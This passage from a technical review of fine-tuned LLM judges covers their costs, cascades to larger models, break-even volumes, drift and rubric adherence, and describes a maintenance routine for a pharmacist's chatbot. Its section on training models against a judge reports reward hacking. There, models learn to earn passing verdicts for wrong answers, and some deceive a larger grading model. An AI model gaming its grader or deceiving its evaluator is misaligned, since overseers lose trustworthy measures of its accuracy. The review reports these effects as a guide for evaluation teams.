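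A roughly hundredfold saving over GPT-4.1 is plausible, but GPT-4.1 is an expensive baseline. GPT-4.1 mini costs $0.75 per 1,000 evaluations in the same table, about a fifth as much. The speed advantage also depends on input length. On the same type of GPU, the Luna-2 judge took 1.2 seconds for 15,000 tokens and 20 seconds for 100,000.

The accuracy results, as F1 scores, look strong:

| Task | GPT-4.1, three runs | Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | Luna-2 3B |
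|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Context adherence | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| Tool selection | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Tone | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Personal information | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.89 |

The scores in the second row are much less impressive than they look. Context adherence means that the supplied documents support an answer, and about 4,400 of the 5,000 test answers met this standard. A judge that answered "true" every time would have a precision of 0.88, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.94. Three of the seven models that Goel and colleagues fine-tuned for this task had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 1.00, so they may have caught almost no unsupported answers. The 3-billion-parameter Llama had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.96, so it must have accepted about 320 of the 600 unsupported answers, and a hospital that relied on this score could miss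 more than half of the errors.

The results are also weak evidence about small label sets, because the training sets that Goel and colleagues describe are so large.

### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

In a cascade, a cheap judge grades everything and passes its uncertain cases to a stronger one. The average cost is:

cost per judgment = cheap judge's cost + share passed on × strong judge's cost

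In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this with Jev, a hosted model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. Jev judged each pair of responses in both orders, and GPT-6 took over when Jev's average confidence was below a threshold fixed in advance. GPT-6 judged 31% of the 1,610 held-out pairs. The cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. The cost share is higher than 31% mainly because the uncertain pairs cost about 30% more than average to judge with GPT-6.

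The saving shrinks as the task gets harder for the cheap judge. On two new sets of difficult questions, GPT-6 judged 74% of the pairs, and the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy but saved only a quarter of the cost. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, reports that a first judge with near-chance accuracy sends 90 to 100% of items to the next judge, which eliminates the saving. A cheap judge can also be confident when it is wrong. When Li and colleagues asked Jev to spot false claims in long answers without any reference text, it was right 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%.

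About 100 expert labels can be enough to set the threshold if the team chooses it cautiously. With that many labels, picking the threshold that looked good enough on them carried a 45% risk of losing more than 2 points of accuracy. Li and colleagues reduced the risk to about 5% by requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to be good enough.

Cascades rarely improve accuracy much, because the stronger judge tends to make the same mistakes as the weaker one. Rao and Callison-Burch found that three other models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors on graded scales, compared with the 50% expected if the errors were independent. Even with thresholds chosen on the test data, cascades from Jev to those models beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. But on seven of nine datasets, the cascades matched the best of the three models at less than half its cost.

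This is a particular problem for a judge trained on a larger model's labels. GPT-5 was right on only 12 of the 39 items that How2Judge got wrong, so passing cases to GPT-5 could correct at most those 12. A judge trained on expert labels may make different errors from a general model, which would make a cascade more useful, but none of these studies tested that with a few hundred labels.

In *AutoRelAnnotator*, Rokon, Desai and colleagues used fine-tuned judges to rate products in Walmart's search results. Their cascade has classifiers of 184 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. The smallest settled 74.5% of items, with 91.2% accuracy on them. Overall accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 88.9% for the largest model alone. The reported saving in computation was 50%, but the paper's timings and the share of items each model handled imply almost 80%. The system needed 1.2 million training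 labels and another 50,000 to calibrate its confidence. When all three models were trained on only 50,000 labels, the smallest was the most accurate, so a larger judge may not do better when labels are scarce.

### Cheap prompted judges

The comparison with GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 is becoming less relevant because some untrained judges are now nearly as cheap as a small fine-tuned one. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 cost 277 times as much as Jev ($12.18 versus $0.044 per 1,000 judgments). Both scored 92.5% on ordinary preference pairs, but on the harder JudgeBench pairs Jev scored 78.6% and GPT-6 93.1%.

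Perplexity's Decider, an open model of the same kind with 27 billion parameters, costs $0.02 per million input tokens. Its output is free, and buyers need no labels for training. Goel and colleagues list the same price for Luna-2. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev and the Decider with inexpensive general models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which cost 16 to 357 times as much. Jev and the Decider were each significantly less accurate than the general models in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

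General models can be cheap too. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had models grade 200 olympiad proofs as pass or fail, with a reference solution in the prompt.

| Judge | Agreement with human graders | Kappa | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.0016 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.0035 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $0.162 |
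| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.66 | $0.035 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |

The two cheap models did as well as the frontier models at between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost, though the frontier models were still better at ranking proofs by quality. With 200 proofs, the order of the models in the table means little. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs. The reference solution probably helped the cheap models most, since Grayzel cites another study in which cheap judges without one trailed by about 10%.

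A cheap judge can still disagree with experts. On essays by English learners, Jev gave the same score as the human raters 13% of the time, and the three general models did so 14 to 30% of the time. Individual raters matched the average of their colleagues 51% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the prompts left out, and expert labels can teach a judge such conventions. But the Decider reached 47 to 51% with no training on the task, so a team should try several cheap models before it pays for labels.

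### The break-even point

Training pays for itself through lower running costs after this many judgments:

break-even volume = extra fixed cost ÷ (prompted judge's cost per judgment − fine-tuned judge's cost per judgment)

The fixed cost should include only labels that the prompted judge wouldn't need. In the earlier split of 1,000 labels, only the 500 training labels count, because a prompted judge would also need the other 500 for development and testing. At $5 each, the training labels cost $2,500. Chang and colleagues paid about $6 each for their human labels.

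Chang and colleagues also report that judging 7,000 sets of instructions with GPT-5 costs about $15, or $0.0021 each. At that price, it would take about 1.2 million judgments to recover $2,500, even if the small judge cost nothing to run. If medical labels cost $42 each, the 500 training labels cost about $21,000 and the break-even volume rises to 9.8 million judgments.

The table repeats the calculation for other judges, again assuming that the small judge costs nothing to run.

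| Prompted judge and task | Cost per 1,000 | To recover $2,500 | To recover $21,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, short items | $0.044 | 57 million | 477 million |
| GPT-OSS-120B, proofs | $1.60 | 1.6 million | 13 million |
| GPT-5, instructions | $2.14 | 1.2 million | 9.8 million |
| GPT-6, short items | $12.18 | 205,000 | 1.7 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, proofs | $35 | 71,000 | 600,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, proofs | $162 | 15,000 | 130,000 |

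The right baseline for the break-even point is the cheapest prompted judge that is accurate enough for the job. Training would pay off after 15,000 proofs compared with Claude Opus 4.7, but only after 1.6 million compared with GPT-OSS-120B, which graded the proofs about as well for a hundredth of the price.

A small judge saves more per judgment when inputs are long. Suppose an expensive model charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Reading 9,000 tokens of patient records and writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning then costs $0.07, so $2,500 of labels pays back after about 36,000 judgments. An 8-billion-parameter judge on a busy GPU at $1 an hour would take about a second and a half per record, or $0.0004, which barely changes the break-even point. But on the summaries of patient records that Croxford and colleagues studied, their trained 8-billion-parameter Llama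 agreed with physicians much less than the prompted o3-mini did.

Other fixed costs can exceed the cost of the labels. Renting a GPU for the training runs costs a few dollars at most, but 25 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour adds $2,500. If the judge has to be available at all times, it needs a GPU that costs $730 a month, as much as 340,000 GPT-5 judgments. Below that monthly volume, using the small judge never recovers the cost of its labels.

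Reducing errors can recover the cost of training much sooner than cheaper inference can. Suppose every wrong verdict takes up five minutes of a pharmacist's time, which costs $42, the same as a label, and the fine-tuned judge makes 5 fewer errors per 100 answers than the best prompted judge. It then recovers the cost of its 500 training labels by avoiding 500 errors, which takes 10,000 judgments, compared with 9.8 million from cheaper inference alone.

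## New questions, newer models and other tasks

A held-out set measures how well a judge grades material like its training data. Once the judge is in use, patients ask about new medicines, the hospital replaces its chatbot, the pharmacist revises the rubric, or a developer asks the pass-or-fail judge to choose between two answers. Any of these changes can lower agreement, often with no visible fault, because the judge keeps returning valid verdicts. Teams can also weaken a judge by training another model to score well with it. Each change leaves different signs:

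| What changes | Sign in the judge's output | Sign in new expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Lower confidence on new topics | Agreement falls on new topics but holds on old ones |
| Models being judged | Pass rate jumps when the new model goes live | Agreement falls on the new model's answers, even to familiar questions |
| Rubric | Pass rate stays the same when the new rule should move it | Errors cluster where the old and new rules differ |
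| Judging format | Unreadable outputs, or a strong preference for one position | Agreement falls at once on every topic |
| Another model trains against the judge | Pass rate climbs steadily | The experts' own pass rate stays flat |

Tracking the pass rate takes no extra work, but the rate also jumps when a new chatbot is better. The judge's confidence is a more direct hint that agreement has fallen. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, the fine-tuned judge JudgeLM was right on 95% of the half of safety comparisons where it was most confident, compared with 82.5% of a random half. Measuring how far agreement has fallen still requires new expert labels.

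### Stronger models and unseen questions

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed evidence on how judges' performance changes over time. They treat the questions and responses a judge receives as draws from two distributions, so they can change one distribution while holding the other fixed.

To imitate the passage of time, they sorted the models that write the responses, called generators, by the share of olympiad-style mathematics problems each one solved. The weak generators, such as Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, solved 17% to 26% of the problems. The strong ones, which were newer or larger, solved 42% to 50%. Each item for the judge paired a correct and an incorrect response from the same generator, so the judge couldn't succeed by recognising a generator's style.

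Singh and colleagues trained an "old" judge on weak generators' responses and a "new" judge on strong generators' responses. They did this for three base models and three training recipes. SFT used explanations from GPT-4o that ended in the correct verdict. DPO trained the judge to prefer those explanations to ones that ended in the wrong verdict, and the third recipe combined the two. A judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the correct response in both orders, so independent guesses would score 25%. The main measures are differences in this accuracy:

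future-proofing = old judge on strong responses − old judge on weak responses

benefit from retraining = new judge on strong responses − old judge on strong responses

backward compatibility = new judge on weak responses − old judge on weak responses

The table gives these in percentage points, calculated from the paper's raw accuracies on questions outside the training data. The last column compares the old judge's accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on new responses to questions it was trained on.

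| Base model and recipe | Old judge on weak responses | Future-proofing | Benefit from retraining | Backward compatibility | Effect of unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 46.1% | −4.2 | +0.3 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 39.4% | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 58.5% | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −4.9 |
| Ministral 8B, SFT | 45.9% | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −2.1 |
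| Ministral 8B, DPO | 56.4% | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −4.6 |
| Ministral 8B, both | 56.7% | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −4.7 |
| Mistral 24B, SFT | 47.5% | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −4.7 |
| Mistral 24B, DPO | 68.6% | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −8.0 |
| Mistral 24B, both | 71.4% | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −5.5 |

Every old judge did worse on the strong generators' responses, by 3.6 points on average, and the untrained base models did worse by 3.5. Those responses were harder to judge, perhaps because their mistakes were less obvious. Singh and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned judges struggle with newer models, but training added almost as much on the strong generators' responses (19.3 points) as on the weak generators' (19.4 points).

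Retraining still helped in every case, by 4.1 points on average, and it helped least with SFT. (The paper's text reports a gain of 7.6 points for Mistral 24B with DPO, but its raw accuracies give 4.4.) The new judges were only 1.1 points worse than the old ones on weak responses, so a team can usually replace an old judge without keeping it for older models. Eight of the nine new judges were more accurate on strong responses than on weak ones, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. Each test set had about 2,500 pairs, so a single difference of 1 or 2 points could be due to chance.

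The results on unseen questions are a better example of training that doesn't carry over. The untrained models scored about the same on both sets of questions, but 17 of the 18 trained judges did worse on unseen ones. The average drop was 4.9 points, and the largest was 10.2, for the new Mistral 24B judge trained with both methods. These judges may have partly memorised the answers to their training problems. The pharmacist's judge could likewise memorise answers to common questions about warfarin and do worse when patients ask about a new drug.

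On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, all the effects were smaller. Accuracy on strong responses fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points, and retraining added 1.3 to 4.4 points. Accuracy was 1.1 to 4.5 points lower on unseen questions. Backward compatibility ranged from −0.2 to +1.4.

Singh and colleagues also tested continual training, which updates the old judge on new responses instead of starting again from the base model. They tested it only with DPO on the mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy on strong responses.

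| Base model | Old judge | Old judge after the update | New judge trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

The paper reports that the advantage of training from scratch largely disappears for Ministral and Mistral, but by these accuracies it is still 4.3 points for Ministral and 3.7 for Mistral. On weak responses, the updated judge did slightly better than the judge trained from scratch for Llama and Mistral, and worse for Ministral. The update lasted one epoch and training from scratch lasted three, so a longer update might have closed some of the gap. There is little reason to prefer an update, since a LoRA judge trains in minutes on a few hundred labels.

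These results are only a rough guide for the pharmacist. All the tasks had checkable answers, and the judges were trained on 70,000 pairs for mathematics and 10,000 for MMLU-Pro. A judge trained on 500 expert labels covers far fewer questions, so most of the questions it grades will be new. Its held-out score already reflects the drop in performance on new questions if the team kept any question used in training out of the test set.

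Results from other studies are similarly mixed. The toxicity judges trained on FairBotBench kept part of their gain on ToxiGen. Ye and Ng (2024), in *Self-Judge*, trained judges on 30,000 instructions and used them to rank 95 models. The ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.63 with GPT-4's, so the two agreed on the order of about 81% of model pairs. That is useful for a leaderboard but is weak evidence of how well the judges score single answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge prompt that its developers tuned on 15 directories of code. It matched human labels 80% of the time on those directories and 51.9% of the time on the full suite of 54 repositories. No weights changed in that case, so prompted judges can also lose agreement with human labels on new data.

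### Switching between pairwise and pointwise judging

The warning that a fine-tuned judge may fail at any task it wasn't trained for goes back to *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, first posted in 2024, which tested four early judges on each other's tasks. The table gives pairwise accuracy on JudgeLM's test set and, in the pointwise column, linear correlation with reference scores on Prometheus's test set. GPT-4 supplied the reference labels for both. The last column gives accuracy on multi-turn MT-Bench conversations.

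| Judge | Format in training | Pairwise | Pointwise | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | Pairwise | 82.4% | 0.40 | 48.7% |
| PandaLM 7B | Pairwise | 66.4% | 0.42 | 55.2% |
| Auto-J 13B | Both | 77.8% | 0.61 | 51.7% |
| Prometheus 13B | Pointwise | 24.6% | 0.86 | 53.2% |
| GPT-4 | – | 84.2% | 0.74 | 66.9% |

Prometheus had the highest pointwise correlation but did very poorly when asked to choose between two responses. When it scored each response separately and a program compared the scores, its pairwise accuracy rose to 54.2%. Some of the failure therefore came from the unfamiliar format, and separate scoring is the better way to get pairwise verdicts from a pointwise judge. All four judges were trained on single-turn material and trailed GPT-4 by at least 11 points on longer conversations.

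The study's explanation is that fine-tuning turns a general model into a classifier for one task. To test this, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write its verdicts, trained the same model as an ordinary classifier, and trained a classifier about a twentieth of the size. On the JudgeLM data, all three reached 81% to 82% accuracy, and their verdicts were much closer to each other's than to GPT-4's. The training data evidently mattered more than the kind of model.

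Later work narrows this conclusion by showing that learning a second format doesn't have to weaken the first. Zangooei and colleagues trained LoRA judges on pairs as well as single answers, which improved pointwise judging by up to 4.7 points on one criterion. Fine-tuning can also make a judge more consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the fine-tuned M-Prometheus-3B had an inconsistency score of 0.245, compared with 0.530 for its base model.

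Fine-tuned judges may still be narrow classifiers, however. The LoRA judges in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that failed on altered records had first passed a test that kept each group of related tasks on one side of the train-test split. Grouping related items this way therefore doesn't rule out that a judge relies on a misleading cue.

### Testing whether the judge follows a changed rubric

The rubric is usually identical in every training example, so a judge can learn to give the right verdicts from the answers alone, and the loss never rewards it for checking the rubric. The soft-prompt judges that worked with no rubric had learned the task this way. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in reward models, which score responses to guide another model's training. A preference label records which response won but not why, so the model learns one unstated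 standard and keeps applying it even when given a different one in writing.

Two of the early judges, Auto-J and Prometheus, behaved like this. On a toxicity test, Auto-J was right 87.4% of the time with instructions about toxicity and 87.7% with its usual general prompt. Prometheus did better without the specific instructions (81.2% against 77.1%). But the prompt still affected Auto-J's judgments on safety comparisons, where its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 71.8% when the researchers removed the specific instructions.

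The base model may have ignored parts of the rubric even before fine-tuning. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) gave an untrained Qwen2.5-7B judge the same medical answers twice, once with the original criterion and once with a criterion that demanded the opposite. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. A perfect judge might not have reached 100%, because another model wrote the reversed criteria and some may not have been true opposites. For example, an answer that names no dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives an incorrect dose". The rates are still low enough that a team should test the base model alongside the fine-tuned judge to see whether training caused the problem.

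Suppose the old rubric failed answers that only advise the patient to ask before combining two drugs, and the pharmacist now decides to accept them. A test of the judge needs two groups of answers, perhaps 40 in each. Answers in the first group give this advice but no warning, so their verdicts should change from "fail" to "pass". Answers in the second group aren't affected by the new rule. The team runs the judge on all 80 answers with the old rubric, the new rubric, and a reworded old rubric that means the same thing.

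A judge that applies the rubric changes its verdicts only on the first group and only under the new rule. If it returns the same 80 verdicts every time, it is not using the rubric. If verdicts change in both groups, or after harmless rewording, it is responding to changes in the text without applying the rule correctly.

Both groups are necessary because a judge can pass either half of the test without judging well. A judge that always answers "fail" is perfectly stable, and one that changes its verdict after any edit catches every real change. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties in seven judges by editing the judged text instead of the rubric. With thresholds set to make the judges comparably stable, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed after only 31.9% of edits that mattered.

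If the judge ignores the new rule, the pharmacist has to relabel the affected training items and retrain the judge, because the old labels would otherwise conflict with the new ones. A team that expects frequent revisions can train on several rubrics from the start. Yu and colleagues trained their model on many written principles, so that the correct ranking of the same responses depended on which principle was in the prompt. The pharmacist could do this on a small scale by labelling some answers under both a strict and a lenient rule. A judge that ignored the rubric would then get some training items wrong, but nobody has shown how many of these labels a LoRA adapter needs to learn to follow the rubric.

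### Training another model against the judge

A good judge can provide rewards for training other models. The developers of the pharmacist's chatbot could generate many answers, have the judge grade them, and train the chatbot to write more answers like the ones that pass. This also trains the chatbot to write bad answers that the judge wrongly passes, because they get the same reward as good ones.

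*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured the effect on school mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B wrote answers, judged them without seeing the correct solution, and trained on its own preferences. Zhou separately checked the answers against the correct solutions. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the judge's reward was the cause.

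Zhou had made the model answer without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that a judge could mistakenly pass. When the model could reason, the gap between the pass rate and true accuracy was only 9 to 13 points. That gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so for a chatbot that is already right 95% of the time it can be at most 5 points, but the remaining errors may be the dangerous ones.

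Adding more judges helped little. Even when judges from three model families all had to approve an answer, they accepted 55% of the wrong ones after training, up from 44% before. Making the judge commit to its own answer before grading the other one helped far more, cutting its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to 1%. This works when a question has one short answer, but the judge has to write more than a single token, which loses much of the saving in inference.

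Models can also learn to exploit fine-tuned judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* trained small judges on a larger model's scores, then trained other models against those judges. A 14-billion-parameter judge that gave only scores had an alpha of 0.88 with the larger model on held-out items. Most of the models trained against such judges eventually got the highest possible score from them, while the larger model's scores for their outputs fell. Bigger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. Models trained against judges that reasoned before scoring also got high scores from the larger model, but they did so by deceiving it.

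The same thing can happen without training any weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a program that rewrote prompts to raise a judge's scores ended up filling every explanation with terms the judge scored highly. A developer who tries 50 chatbot prompts and keeps the one with the highest pass rate is doing a mild version of this. The experts should therefore grade a random sample of the winning system's answers, and the developers should never use those grades to choose between versions.

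### A maintenance routine

Maintaining a judge requires two sets of expert labels. A new random sample shows whether the judge still agrees with the experts on current questions and models. A fixed test set shows whether the judge itself has changed, for example after a software update or retraining.

The pharmacist could label 100 randomly chosen answers each month without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose agreement was 88% on the original 300 held-out items. By the earlier arithmetic on sample sizes, a monthly figure of 80% or lower is unlikely to be chance, so it is a reasonable trigger for investigating. The chance of a false alarm over a year is still roughly one in five, so the team should label another 100 or 200 answers before acting. A real drop of 5 points would trigger the alarm in only about one month in four. Pooling three months of labels lowers the threshold from a drop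 of 8 points to one of about 5. The team should also take a sample immediately whenever the chatbot, the rubric or the prompt format changes.

If a fine-tuned judge's agreement with experts drops, the team should test the base model, with its best prompt, on the same new sample before retraining. This takes no extra labels. If agreement has fallen by about the same amount for both, as in the mathematics experiments, the answers have probably become harder to judge, and a stronger base model or more information in the prompt may help more than new labels. If it has fallen only for the fine-tuned judge, that judge's training is out of date and the team should retrain it. The team should also retrain or replace the judge once it no longer clearly beats the best affordable prompted judge, however high its agreement is.

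The team can then add the monthly labels to the training set, holding some back to test the new version. The evidence from continual training suggests that it is better to start again from the base model and train on the old and new labels together. Any extra labels bought for each retraining add to the fixed cost in the break-even calculation.

Before the new judge replaces the old one, both should grade the fixed test set and the held-back recent items. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes how the education company MagicSchool compared its judges before and after a revision, using the same 2,482 items and separate pools of known serious failures. The first comparison shows how often a judge raises an alarm, and the second shows whether a revision that reduces alarms also makes the judge miss real failures. Some pools held as few as 12 failures, and a judge that catches all 12 could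 still be missing a fifth of such cases, so the pharmacist should add every new serious failure to the test pool.

If the rubric changes, the pharmacist has to relabel the affected items in the fixed set, and both versions of the judge should grade the relabelled set. Pass rates from before and after a change of judge are not directly comparable. If the old judge passes 75% of the fixed set and the new one passes 70%, a 5-point fall in the chatbot's pass rate after the switch may come entirely from the judge.
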